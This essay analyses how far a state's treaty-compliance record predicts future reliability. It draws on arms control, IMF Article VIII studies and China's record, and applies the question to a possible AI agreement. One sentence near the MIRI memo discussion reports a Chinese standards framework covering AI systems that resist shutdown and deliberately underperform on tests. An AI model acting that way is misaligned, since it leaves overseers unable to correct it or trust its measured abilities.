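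That comparison gives the ratio of their detection rates but not the rates themselves. Feinstein's method estimates the rates by assuming mathematical forms for F and G. Another way is to send both inspectors to the same 100 plants. Say Ana finds 20 violations, Ben finds 10, and five are on both lists. Ben caught five of Ana's 20, or a quarter. If Ben catches a quarter of all violations, the 10 on his list imply 40 in total, of which Ana found half. This works only if the two miss violations independently. If both notice blatant violations and overlook subtle ones, their lists overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate of 40 is too low because it still undercounts the subtle violations.

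Feinstein's basic model also assumes no false alarms and no hidden factor that makes a plant both more likely to cheat and better at concealing it. Analysts can test some of these assumptions in tax or safety data, which cover thousands of inspections. Testing them is harder in arms control, where there are only a handful of states and few inspections, and nobody assigns inspectors at random.

The CFC-11 case comes closest to what the method needs. The wind that carries air from Shandong to Gosan affects detection but presumably didn't influence a foam manufacturer's decision to use a banned gas. With stations downwind of enough countries, researchers could compare similar cases and estimate how much they were missing elsewhere. They can't do this for a secret weapons programme, because its managers choose the site, the cover story and the depth of the cavity with the detectors in mind. Whatever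 makes detection harder therefore also makes the violation more attractive.

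## Easy commitments and self-chosen treaties

Even if observers caught every violation, a compliance record would depend on what the state had promised. Keeping easy promises is weak evidence of reliability, because unreliable governments keep them too. Governments also decide which treaties to join, so they largely choose the commitments by which observers later judge them.

### Why many lapses may not be cheating

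*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) makes the best-known case for expecting states to keep their word. It argues that states generally tend to comply with treaties and seldom break them on purpose. Officials don't have time to reconsider every obligation, so they follow the rule by default, and a colleague who wants to break it has to persuade them. International law binds a state only with its consent, and years of negotiation shape a treaty around the interests of the governments that will be bound by it. Officials also tend to believe that they ought to obey the law.

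When states fall short, Chayes and Chayes usually attribute it to ambiguity, weak capacity or the passage of time. Washington accused the Soviet Union of arms control violations every year, but Chayes and Chayes considered every charge debatable except the one about a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Capacity matters because many treaties require governments to change what private parties do. A state may promise to cut sulphur dioxide by 30%, but power stations and cars emit the gas, so the government must pass laws and find people to enforce them before emissions fall. The illegal CFC-11 production in eastern China looks like a failure of this kind. The economic changes a treaty calls for can also take years, so a party may be behind schedule without deliberately defying the treaty.

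Critics named this view the managerial school because it treats noncompliance as a problem to manage and gives punishment little role. If it is right, many violations are weak evidence about a state's reliability, since a reliable government with poor regulators would commit them too. But it doesn't explain every case. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on European air pollution has a clear text and gave its parties enough time to meet their targets, but some still missed them. Statistical tests show no sign that states with more political capacity complied better.

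The idea that states mostly comply is also less certain than it sounds. Chayes and Chayes call it an assumption and say nobody can verify the general level of compliance. They ask how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. A simple count of those five borders gives Iraq a compliance rate of 60%, but it gives an invasion no more weight than a respected border.

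Chayes and Chayes also cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who reviewed two centuries of American foreign relations and found only 40 "theoretically interesting" cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient and the government faced a serious question of whether to honour it. Between 1789 and 1979 the United States made 10,189 treaties and other international agreements. Chayes and Chayes use the 40 cases to support their view that wilful violation is rare, but the number also suggests that serious temptation is rare. Even if Keohane missed nine cases out of ten, about 96% of those agreements would never have raised a serious question of whether to comply.

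### The orchestra that plays easy pieces

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good but dispute what follows from it. They imagine a school board member who has cut the budget for music and wants to know whether the cuts did harm. She attends 15 concerts in her own district and 15 in a rival district that kept its funding, and counts the mistakes. Both sets of orchestras make very few, although hers have lost 75% of their rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn where they would once have tried Mahler or Stravinsky.

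States choose their treaties, and few governments will spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect everyone to break. A high compliance rate could therefore mean that states would keep any agreement, or that they only make agreements that are easy to keep. To tell which, an observer has to control for difficulty, which Downs and colleagues call depth. Ideally, depth would measure how much of the benefit available from perfect cooperation a treaty captures. Nobody can observe that, so they use the definition given earlier, which is how far a treaty moves states from what they would have done anyway.

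They then use a model of a tariff treaty to show why depth and enforcement should go together. Two countries would each charge a 100% tariff on the other's goods if they had no treaty, and a treaty cuts both tariffs by the same percentage. Each country gains when the other cuts, but in any single period it does better still by keeping its own tariff high. The only penalty for cheating is that both sides go back to high tariffs for some number of periods, k. In simplified form, the threat is enough if

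gain from cheating once ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) × benefit of the treaty per period

The discount factor, δ, is how much a government values a benefit next period compared with the same benefit now. Downs and colleagues set it at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5%. The sum in brackets is then 0.95 for one period of punishment, 1.85 for two and 19 for punishment that never ends.

In their example, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs two periods of punishment to hold. As the cut gets deeper, the benefit of the treaty and the gain from cheating both grow, but the gain from cheating grows faster, because a country further from its preferred tariff gains more by returning to it. At a cut of 37.19%, cheating once is worth as much as a country would lose if cooperation ended for good, so no threat to end cooperation can support a deeper treaty.

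The numbers depend on the example's formulas and are not estimates for any real tariff, but the reasoning is general. Punishment deters governments less when they care less about the future. With δ at 0.5, even endless punishment takes away the equivalent of only one period's benefits from a cheater. Slow detection also weakens deterrence, since a country whose cheating goes unnoticed for several periods collects the gain several times before the punishment starts.

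Under the 5% treaty, a government that cares only about its own payoff will comply perfectly if its partner would retaliate against a violation for two periods. An observer therefore couldn't distinguish its compliance record from that of a government that always keeps its word. The two would behave differently only under an agreement too deep for the available punishment to enforce, and governments tend to avoid such agreements.

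### How much the treaties asked for

If punishment were unimportant, we would expect many agreements that required states to change course sharply but did not provide for punishing violations. Downs and colleagues looked for such agreements and found few. In arms control, the 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States was building none, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had under construction. The SALT II treaty required cuts in launchers, but it allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to grow by 40%, and total nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%. The arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat noticed a "remarkable compatibility" between its limits and what both sides already planned to build.

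Environmental agreements followed the same pattern. Most cuts in ozone-destroying gases came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, and two economists whom Downs and colleagues cite thought the treaty mainly recorded reductions that polluters were already willing to make. Their judgement concerns the original 1987 treaty, which governments later tightened into a full ban. By about 2013, the ban was strict enough for some Chinese manufacturers to profit from breaking it.

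Where commitments deepened, enforcement also became stronger. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade treaty, members formally authorised retaliation only once, because the accused state could veto it. The World Trade Organization, which replaced the GATT system in 1995 with more demanding rules, made authorisation nearly automatic. The managerial school often cites oil tankers to support its view, but Downs and colleagues use the same case against it. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and discharges were 3 to 30 times the limit. New rules then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. As the managerial school points out, inspectors could check for a tank much more easily than for a discharge. But ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate,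 which cost the operator about $20,000 a day.

Downs and colleagues also examine deliberate violations, and their best example is the naval treaties between the world wars. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* each came to nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%. The carriers are a less convincing case, because Washington relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack, which is the sort of ambiguity that Chayes and Chayes describe. The battleship *Yamato*, 95% heavier than Japan had announced, does not belong on the list, because Japan laid it down in 1937, after its withdrawal had taken effect.

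Downs and colleagues expect states' choice of treaties to distort the record of violations less than the record of compliance. States sign few demanding agreements but are more tempted to break them, so these agreements should make up a larger share of violations than of treaties. A critic's list of a state's breaches will therefore lean towards hard commitments, and a defender's list of kept promises towards easy ones. Both lists can be accurate and still be poor evidence of how the state would treat a moderately difficult commitment.

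### Judging depth

A good defense of shallow agreements is that they can be worth having even if they require little. Chayes and Chayes argue that a loose agreement, often dismissed as the lowest common denominator, may be where governments start to take a problem seriously. Downs and colleagues see nothing wrong with shallow cooperation as such, but they object to treating success with easy agreements as a sign that harder ones would succeed without better enforcement. The same objection applies to treating a state's compliance with easy agreements, however useful they were, as a sign that it would comply with harder ones.

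A more awkward problem is that depth depends on a baseline nobody can observe, which is what the state would have done without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest using either the state of affairs when the treaty was signed or the trend up to then, and they concede that both are crude. The choice can determine whether a treaty seems to have required anything. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles, adds 100 a year and then signs a treaty that freezes its force for five years. The treaty required no change from the day of signing, but compared with the earlier trend, it kept the country from building 500 missiles. Timing also complicates the baseline, because factories that cut their emissions before a treaty takes effect may have been preparing for it or may have made the cuts anyway.

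Some deep agreements have also held. Downs and colleagues acknowledge this, citing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, and the START agreement, which cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30% and warheads by about 40%. They hesitate to call these treaties deep because doing so means measuring change against the behaviour of a Soviet system that no longer existed. Nobody, they write, would judge the depth of NATO by comparing Germany's behaviour during the Second World War with its behaviour afterwards. This objection is stronger for START than for the INF Treaty, because Moscow signed the INF Treaty four years before the Soviet Union dissolved and destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under it.

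A state may comply with a treaty because it fears retaliation, even if the treaty has no formal penalties. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes that Downs and colleagues found that the expectation of punishment for any dramatic breach helped uphold some American-Soviet arms agreements that had no enforcement provisions. Each side could have responded to a breach by building more weapons. Such compliance is good evidence that a state responds to incentives, but weaker evidence of how it would act if its partner couldn't retaliate.

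### Who signs

A state's choice of which treaties to join distorts its compliance record, even when the depth of those treaties is known. Suppose that 20 treaties are open for signature. One state joins only the ten that suit it and keeps them all. Another joins all 20 and keeps 17. The first state's compliance rate is 100% and the second's is 85%, although the second has kept seven more treaties. The first state's record also gives a forecaster no direct evidence of how it would behave under an agreement like the ten it refused.

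Political scientists have studied this problem most closely in the rules of the International Monetary Fund. Members that accept Article VIII of its treaty promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as an importer's purchase of foreign currency to pay a supplier. In 2000, Beth Simmons found that accepting the obligation made a government up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, even after accounting for several economic and political differences.

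Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of the years observed and nonsignatories in 76%. But the IMF encouraged countries to accept Article VIII once they had lifted most of their restrictions. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before they signed, and in those years they behaved much like countries that had already signed. The difference between signatories and nonsignatories may therefore come from the commitment itself or from whatever led countries to sign.

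Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as growth or foreign reserves. Von Stein was worried about differences nobody had measured, such as how committed a government was to open markets. Her model has one equation for whether a country signs and others for whether it restricts payments, with separate versions for signatories and nonsignatories. In outline:

tendency to sign = measured factors + u

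tendency to restrict = measured factors + e

The terms u and e stand for everything left out. The ordinary comparison is sound if they are unrelated, but if a hidden commitment to open markets raises u and lowers e, the estimate of the treaty's effect will include the effect of that commitment. Von Stein estimated the correlation between u and e at about −0.53 for signatories, which is strong evidence of such a hidden factor. For nonsignatories it was about −0.34, too uncertain to rule out zero. She then predicted how an average nonsignatory would behave if it signed and nothing else about it changed, including the hidden factors.

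By that estimate, signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions in its first year without them and had almost no effect afterwards. Selection accounted for 31% to 95% of the effect estimated with the ordinary method. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly works as a screen. Qualifying for it takes so much effort that governments that don't intend to comply stay out, and those that get in would mostly have complied anyway.

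### Screening and constraining at once

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They agreed that governments do not sign at random, and added that a promise would be worthless if they did. But a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. A government may sign because it intends to comply, then, in an unforeseen crisis, hold back from restrictions because it has staked its reputation on avoiding them. The treaty may even improve a government's conduct before it signs, if the government is preparing to make the promise.

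Simmons and Hopkins also found faults in von Stein's statistics. To make her method work, she had included a variable marking the years after a country signed, and this variable predicts signing perfectly. In such cases the procedure has no correct solution, even if the software reports one. Simmons and Hopkins then reran the model with the hidden correlation set to zero, to see how much of the drop in the treaty effect came from selection. Selection accounted for only about four points. Most of the rest came from other choices, such as how to allow for the time since a country's last restriction.

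For their own analysis, they used matching, starting with 66 countries that signed during the period and looking for similar countries that had not, in six-year windows that ended a year after signing. Most candidates were unsuitable because their estimated chance of signing averaged 2%, against 43% for the signatories. The final samples contained 42 to 47 signatories, each paired with a country that had restricted payments just as often over the previous four years. To capture the political will that von Stein thought was hidden, they also accounted for whether a country was open to foreign capital, belonged to the GATT or World Trade Organization, and was democratic.

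| Estimate for Article VIII | Fall in the chance of restrictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Simmons's original analysis (2000) | Up to 27 |
| Von Stein, allowing for hidden selection | 13 in the first year without restrictions, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins, von Stein's model with hidden selection switched off | 14 if the last restriction was in the past year, 16 a year later |
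| Simmons and Hopkins, the same model with it switched on | 10 and 13 |
| Simmons and Hopkins, matched countries | 18 in the year of signing, 24 in the year after |

The matching estimates are large but imprecise. The 95% interval for the year after signing runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, and the one for the year of signing just includes zero. Simmons and Hopkins admit that matching also assumes no important hidden factor remains, and such factors were von Stein's whole concern.

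Researchers can use the statistician Paul Rosenbaum's sensitivity test to estimate how strong such a factor would need to be to undo a result. They assume that something unmeasured made one country in each matched pair more likely to sign than the other, then recalculate the result for the worst case. In an invented example, there are 20 pairs in which only one country restricted payments, and in 15 of them it was the nonsignatory. If signing had no effect and there was no hidden factor, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 2% of the time. If a hidden factor could raise the odds of signing by half, such a split could occur nearly 13% of the time even if signing had no effect, and the result would no longer be convincing. The lower end of Simmons and Hopkins's interval is so close to zero that a fairly modest hidden factor might undo their finding as well.

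In *When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (2009), Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and Camber Warren studied countries where a government with different politics had replaced the one that signed. They found that Article VIII still restrained the new government. This comes closer to testing reliability, because the new government had not made the promise and might well have preferred to be free of it.

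### What joining can predict

Because states choose which treaties to join, good conduct by a treaty's members doesn't show that the treaty caused it, but membership can still help a forecaster. Article VIII members tend to keep payments open, which is what a prospective lender needs to know, whether the treaty makes them do so or only attracts governments that would have done so anyway. In *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013), the political scientist Yonatan Lupu treats the treaties that states join like the votes that legislators cast, and uses the whole pattern to estimate each state's preferences. Lupu then uses those estimates to compare states that joined a human rights treaty with states that were about as likely to join but did not. On this comparison, the UN convention on discrimination against women improved conduct, but the Convention Against Torture and the main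 covenant on civil and political rights had no clear effect.

Joining a treaty is stronger evidence of a government's sincerity when joining is harder. If 60% of sincere governments and 10% of insincere ones would join a treaty with a demanding entry test, a sincere government is six times as likely to join as an insincere one. If the figures are 90% and 80% because anyone can sign and nobody checks, a sincere government is only about 1.1 times as likely to join. Chayes and Chayes cite human rights as a field where a government may sign a treaty to satisfy an audience while having little intention of carrying it out.

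A state's compliance record also helps predict only how it will treat similar commitments. We can infer something about a country's payments policy from its acceptance of Article VIII, because the IMF reviewed that policy first, but little about whether its government would let foreign inspectors into its laboratories. A state that has joined ten treaties it liked will probably keep an eleventh of the same kind. If the eleventh resembles treaties it refused, its record on the ten is a poor guide, and the refusals may be a better one.

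A state can be unreliable even if a forecast that it will comply is correct. Von Stein warns that if the conditions that led a state to sign changed, the legal commitment would do little to constrain it. A state that signed because it already preferred to comply is a safe partner as long as it keeps that preference. If Simmons and Hopkins are right, it will stay somewhat safer than a nonsignatory even after its preference changes, so their dispute with von Stein matters more to someone negotiating a 20-year agreement than to someone forecasting next year's compliance.

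### China and the test ban

China's decision to stop nuclear testing is one of the strongest items on its record, but it also shows how hard it is to judge a commitment's depth. China kept testing about twice a year while negotiators worked on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, according to the Wisconsin Project's *China's Nuclear Update 1999* (1999). In June 1996, after China's 44th test, state media announced that the country would conduct one more before September "to ensure the safety of its nuclear weapons" and then stop, The Independent reported at the time. The 45th test followed in late July. *China's last explosion ends nuclear tests* (Poole, 1996) reports that China declared a moratorium hours before talks resumed in Geneva, where negotiators still had no agreed text. China signed the treaty on September 24.

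Even without the CTBT, China would quite possibly have stopped nuclear testing, or at least slowed down. It had finished a series of tests on its own schedule and was the last of the five declared nuclear powers to stop. CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a Stanford report sympathetic to Beijing, says that China already had an effective nuclear force for self-defence and gave priority to economic growth. Staying out of the treaty would also have been uncomfortable, because the UN General Assembly had approved the text by 158 votes to 3, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

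*Nuclear Weapons after the Comprehensive Test Ban* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 1996) reports that critics at the time doubted a nuclear test ban would constrain any weapons programme much. One reason was that improving missiles had become more important than improving warheads, as Eric Arnett, the book's editor, observed elsewhere. China roughly doubled its nuclear arsenal between 2020 and 2025, by outside estimates, without a known nuclear test.

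China also helped to write the rules it was joining. According to CISAC, it held out late in the talks for safeguards against the abuse of on-site inspections, and for a condition that the treaty take full legal effect only after every state able to test had joined. Britain and Russia favoured a similar condition. The condition still keeps the treaty and its inspections from taking effect.

There is a serious case that the restraint still disadvantaged China. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and China 45, so a ban locked in a large American lead in test data, which weapons designers need to check computer models and develop new warheads. Arnett thought the ban would have an important effect on established arsenals and called China's acceptance a watershed in its arms control policy. China's negotiator, Sha Zukang, listed several disappointments with the final text,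 according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence institute.

If China would otherwise have kept up two tests a year, it has given up about 60 tests over 30 years of its moratorium. If it had no further need to test in 1996, the moratorium required almost no restraint at first. The second assumption is more plausible for the early years, but it becomes less so over time, because a country that is enlarging and modernising its arsenal has more reason to want new designs. The later years are therefore better evidence of its reliability than the earlier ones, if the disputed charge about 2020 is false. Even then, fear of retaliation may explain much of the restraint. A Chinese test would have given Washington a reason to resume its own, and the United States, with better instruments and far more data, might have gained more than China from a new round of testing.

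### The missile treaty China stayed out of

China has no record of compliance with limits on medium-range missiles, because it never accepted any. The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. China was not a party and built many such missiles. In 2017 Harry Harris, then the US commander in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95% of the missiles in China's rocket force would have violated the treaty if China had been a party. When the Trump administration later proposed bringing China into nuclear arms talks with Russia, Beijing refused.

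The baseline is unusually clear here because China built the missiles. Joining the treaty would have required China to give up most of a force it considered vital for a war over Taiwan, while the United States could have relied on ships and aircraft the treaty did not cover. A tally of the treaties China has kept and broken omits this refusal, although it is better evidence of what China will accept than several easy promises would be. The refusal suggests that Beijing will reject a limit that cuts deeply into a capability it values, at least when it sees little in return.

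Refusing to sign a treaty does not indicate dishonesty, however. A government that meant to cheat could have joined, taken credit for joining and hidden some missiles, much as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. China's refusal is modest evidence that it does not sign every treaty it is offered, which fits the screening argument and makes the treaties it does sign a little more informative. The evidence is only modest because large missile forces are hard to hide and inspectors would have looked for them.

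China is not always absent from an agreement by choice. In 2004 it applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that coordinate limits on missile exports, but the members did not admit it, largely because they doubted its export controls. It would be wrong to count this as a treaty China avoided, although the members' doubts are relevant to its record.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which China joined when it took effect in 1997, allows international inspectors into chemical plants. China has a huge chemical industry and has received hundreds of inspections. Opening so many plants to foreigners is a real burden, and it counts against the idea that Beijing will never accept intrusive verification. But China said it had already ended its own small weapons programme, and it had a particular reason to want the treaty, which obliges Japan to destroy the hundreds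 of thousands of chemical munitions its forces left on Chinese soil in 1945. China accepted inspectors in an industry where it had little to protect, under a treaty that brought it a large benefit. This is weak evidence that it would admit them to facilities it regards as strategic.

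## How advocates choose their examples

Advocates pick their examples from the treaties a government has already chosen to sign. A writer with room for three examples has to leave out hundreds of agreements, and the first three that come to mind are seldom typical.

### Why the memorable case wins

In *Availability* (1973), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman played people recordings of 39 names. Some recordings had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others reversed the sexes. Of 99 listeners asked which sex was more common, 80 chose the one with the famous names, which was always the smaller group. Other listeners, asked to write down the names, remembered about 12 of the 19 famous ones and 8 of the 20 others. People seem to judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. The Soviet biological weapons programme is easier to think of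 than an air transport agreement that both parties have honoured for 40 years.

Vivid detail can also lead people to ignore a base rate, which is how common something is in general. In another 1973 experiment, Kahneman and Tversky gave people short character sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer. Other people read the same sketches but were told that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the second set of readers should have put the odds of an engineer more than five times as high, but both sets gave nearly the same answers. Without a sketch, they used the proportions correctly, but even an uninformative sketch led them to ignore the proportions and guess about 50%. A detailed story about one treaty can likewise lead readers to ignore the base rate, even if they know roughly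 how often states break treaties.

Researchers make a related mistake when they pick cases by outcome. Barbara Geddes described it in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Political scientists had studied fast-growing economies such as Taiwan and South Korea, noticed that their governments repressed trade unions, and inferred that repression helped growth. When Geddes looked at developing countries generally, the relationship almost disappeared. Many governments had repressed unions and stayed poor, but researchers looking for the causes of growth had no reason to study them.

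The same thing can happen with broken treaties. Suppose rival states signed 50 agreements, 40 of them hard to verify, and broke five, four of which were hard to verify. Someone who studies only the five broken agreements will find that 80% were hard to verify and will probably blame poor verification. But states broke four of the 40 agreements that were hard to verify and one of the ten that were easy, so the rate was 10% for both. The rates for real treaties may well differ, but a list of broken treaties alone can't show whether they do.

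### What three recent arguments rest on

Dodge and Hochberg write that China has a "consistent history" of avoiding its trade obligations, which is a claim about frequency. In the footnote, they cite one article as a "concrete example", Robert Atkinson's *Who Lost Lucent?* in American Affairs, about how North American makers of telephone equipment lost their lead.

Atkinson's account of China is detailed and damaging. Beijing let foreign companies sell equipment only if they manufactured in China with local partners and handed over technology. Imports supplied the whole Chinese market in 1982 and none of it by 2000. But China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) at the end of 2001, so none of this could have broken its WTO commitments. Atkinson cites a scholar who expected the terms of entry to stop Beijing from telling phone companies whose equipment to buy, and comments, "In fact,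 nothing changed." He also reports that Beijing later guaranteed Huawei and ZTE, China's two big manufacturers, a third each of the market for 5G contracts. If he and the scholar are both right, this looks like a real breach, but only one, in one industry. Atkinson also sees a strong case that the main cause of the American industry's decline was the US government's long campaign to break up AT&T. Protection was common in other countries too. Deutsche Telekom, for example, bought 99.5% of its equipment from German firms between 1994 and 1998.

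Dodge and Hochberg's next footnote, on how Beijing uses state power in technological competition, cites an essay by Hochberg. Their statement that Beijing "intends to cheat" has no footnote. They support it with an argument about Chinese institutions and comparisons to Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and to the Soviet Union. They later cite a US government compliance report, but for Russia's violations.

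The article mentions a recent hacking campaign against about 30 targets, which the AI company Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and recent attempts by Chinese entities to access restricted American chips through cloud services. Both are good reasons for American officials to be wary. But Dodge and Hochberg do not name a Chinese commitment that either one broke, and evading another country's export controls is different from breaking one's own promise.

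Their argument that American courts would enforce a treaty and the Chinese Communist Party would not is stronger than their argument from history, because it doesn't depend on a list of past breaches. But the Party could also use its power over companies to make them comply, as Chinese authorities did when they closed illegal CFC-11 factories. Beijing would decide whether companies comply, and we can't predict its decision from China's institutions alone.

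The R Street Institute's main cases are Japan's exit from the naval treaties and the Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, which it notes South Africa and Iraq also broke. It doesn't claim that China has a bad record, and the only Chinese conduct it describes is Beijing's decision to send diplomats without technical expertise to AI talks with the Biden administration. Every treaty it discusses failed, so its choice of cases has the problem that Geddes identified. It blames both failures on difficult verification and how little a state loses by defecting. That explanation fits the Soviet case but not the Japanese one, because Japan withdrew openly and the institute treats warship tonnage as something inspectors could measure when it complains that AI has no equivalent.

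The institute's best argument is that a limit on AI gives countries that break it an advantage over those that obey it if nobody can check compliance. The Soviet programme alone is enough to prove that this can happen, however rare it is. The institute therefore favours talks, crisis channels and voluntary norms over a binding agreement. Its argument would apply equally to an agreement with a state that had never broken its word, so it is no reason to think better or worse of China.

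MIRI's memo selects the opposite kind of example. It opens by saying that China has "consistently signaled a willingness" to engage on AI governance since at least 2017, and the October 2026 version supports this with 13 entries, nearly all of them statements. The title makes clear that the memo collects favourable signals, but "consistently" is still a claim about frequency, as is Dodge and Hochberg's "consistent history". The 2017 document it cites is China's national AI plan, which also set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Both camps use Beijing's global action plan of July 2025 as evidence. MIRI lists it as a sign of willingness to cooperate, while Dodge and Hochberg see Beijing's proposals that month as an attempt to set the rules to its own advantage.

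The memo is most useful against people who say that China would never discuss limits on AI. One counterexample is enough to refute that claim, and the memo has several, including a speech by Xi. It cannot show that China would keep an agreement, because a government that planned to cheat would also call for one. Dodge and Hochberg agree with MIRI that China wants an AI agreement but disagree about why. The most helpful entry here may be a framework, added by MIRI in October, from TC260, the body that sets China's cybersecurity and AI standards. It covers reports of AI systems resisting shutdown and deliberately underperforming on tests. Chinese engineers will use this technical document, so it is a less obvious place for diplomatic posturing than a speech to foreigners and somewhat better evidence that the concern is real.

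### When one breach should outweigh many kept promises

A sceptic can reply that breaches differ enormously in size, and that a hundred honoured fishing agreements would be no comfort after an attack with smallpox. This is right, and a simple calculation shows how far it goes. Let q be the chance that the other side breaks an agreement. Let B be what a country gains if both sides keep it and L what it loses if the other side breaks it, both compared with having no agreement. Signing is worthwhile on average if

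(1 − q) × B > q × L, which is the same as q < B / (B + L)

If the gain (B) and the loss (L) are equal, a country should sign as long as the chance of a breach is below 50%. If the loss is 99 times the gain, the chance has to be below 1%.

A clean record can rarely establish a figure that low. If a state has kept n comparable agreements, and observers would have caught any breach, the record rules out breach rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Thirty clean agreements rule out rates above about 10%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300, and no state has signed 300 agreements that resemble a treaty on advanced AI. When the stakes are this lopsided, sceptics are right that past compliance isn't enough and the agreement needs some other protection, such as inspections or a way to catch up quickly after a breach.

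The size of a disaster, however, should affect L, not q. Readers count the Soviet programme twice if remembering it leads them to conclude that breaches are likely, and they then demand an extra margin because breaches are terrible.

L also depends on what would happen without an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg expect the United States to win an open race, so for them L is large, because the United States would lose its lead if China broke a treaty. People who fear AI itself, as MIRI does, may think that without a treaty both countries would race to build systems that neither can control. In that case a broken treaty would be not much worse than no treaty, so L is small and B is huge. China's compliance record is evidence about q but provides almost none about B or L, and most of the disagreement may be about those.

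### The understanding on commercial hacking

Two of the best-known examples in arguments about whether China keeps its word come from Xi's news conference with Barack Obama on September 25, 2015. Obama announced an understanding that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage, according to the White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). Xi said through an interpreter that the two governments would not "engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual properties", without mentioning commercial advantage. The written version covered only theft meant to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, a summary for the US Congress by Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, adds that the two countries also agreed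 to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity.

A break-in therefore counts as a breach only if someone steals intellectual property, the government carries out or knowingly supports the theft, and the purpose is commercial. Stealing missile designs for the army is not a breach, because the purpose is military.

Outsiders mostly see the break-ins. The best-known public count is in *Redline Drawn* (2016) by FireEye, an American security company that had tracked 72 groups it believed to be based in China or working in China's interest. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, these groups broke into 262 networks, 182 of them American. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives monthly figures of more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. These can't all be new break-ins, because four months at the April 2014 rate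 would exceed the total of 262. FireEye evidently counted a break-in again for each month it remained active.

Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters story, reported a 90% drop over two years and said that China appeared to be abiding by its pledge. FireEye was more cautious, noting that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and that 13 groups were still breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan afterwards. The intruders were packaging files, apparently to take them, in two of the ten later cases FireEye lists, but FireEye does not report seeing trade secrets leave the network in any of the ten.

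At least three things could explain the decline, and they have different implications for China's reliability. One is that US pressure led China to hold back. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for commercial hacking, and in the weeks before Xi's visit the Obama administration signaled that it was preparing sanctions. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that some in the administration saw the drop as proof that its approach had worked. The start of the decline fits the timing of the indictments much better than that of the pledge. If this explanation is right, China's promise may have added little.

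The decline may also have been a side effect of Xi's changes at home. Xi was bringing military hackers under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for their own ends, which would have reduced freelance hacking regardless of what Beijing had promised Obama. The timing fits only partly, because the anti-corruption campaign was under way by early 2013, but the reorganisation that gave cyber units a new place in the armed forces came on the last day of 2015, after most of the decline.

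The hackers may also have become harder to catch. After a report in late 2014 exposed one group's main tool, the group switched to others, some of which could evade detection. As in Feinstein's model, a 90% fall in known break-ins could come entirely from fewer break-ins, entirely from a lower detection rate, or from a fall of about 68% in each. FireEye's evidence doesn't suggest that concealment explains the whole decline, since FireEye saw no coordinated change in methods and one group used the same tools throughout. Another group apparently stopped attacking American organisations but kept breaking into networks in Taiwan, India and Japan, which looks more like a change of targets than concealment. FireEye also sees mainly its own customers' networks, so nobody can say precisely how much of the decline each of the three explanations accounts for.

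The later evidence is worse for China. In March 2018 USTR, the US trade office, found that the Chinese government was still conducting and supporting commercial hacking. FreightWaves' *USTR* reports that an update that November said the theft had "increased in frequency and sophistication" since March. Asia Times presented USTR's conclusion as a finding that China had broken the 2015 agreement. USTR was arguing for tariffs at the time, which is a reason to look for other evidence.

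Some examples come from American indictments. In November 2017 prosecutors unsealed an indictment charging three people at Boyusec, a security firm in Guangzhou, with stealing commercial secrets about satellite navigation from the American company Trimble in early 2016, a few months after China's 2015 pledge against such theft. The indictment did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering the theft. FireEye had named navigation as a technology with both military and commercial uses, so the purpose of the theft and the state's role were both open to argument. In December 2018 prosecutors went further and accused two hackers of stealing from dozens of technology companies while working with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusation, and no court has tried the case.

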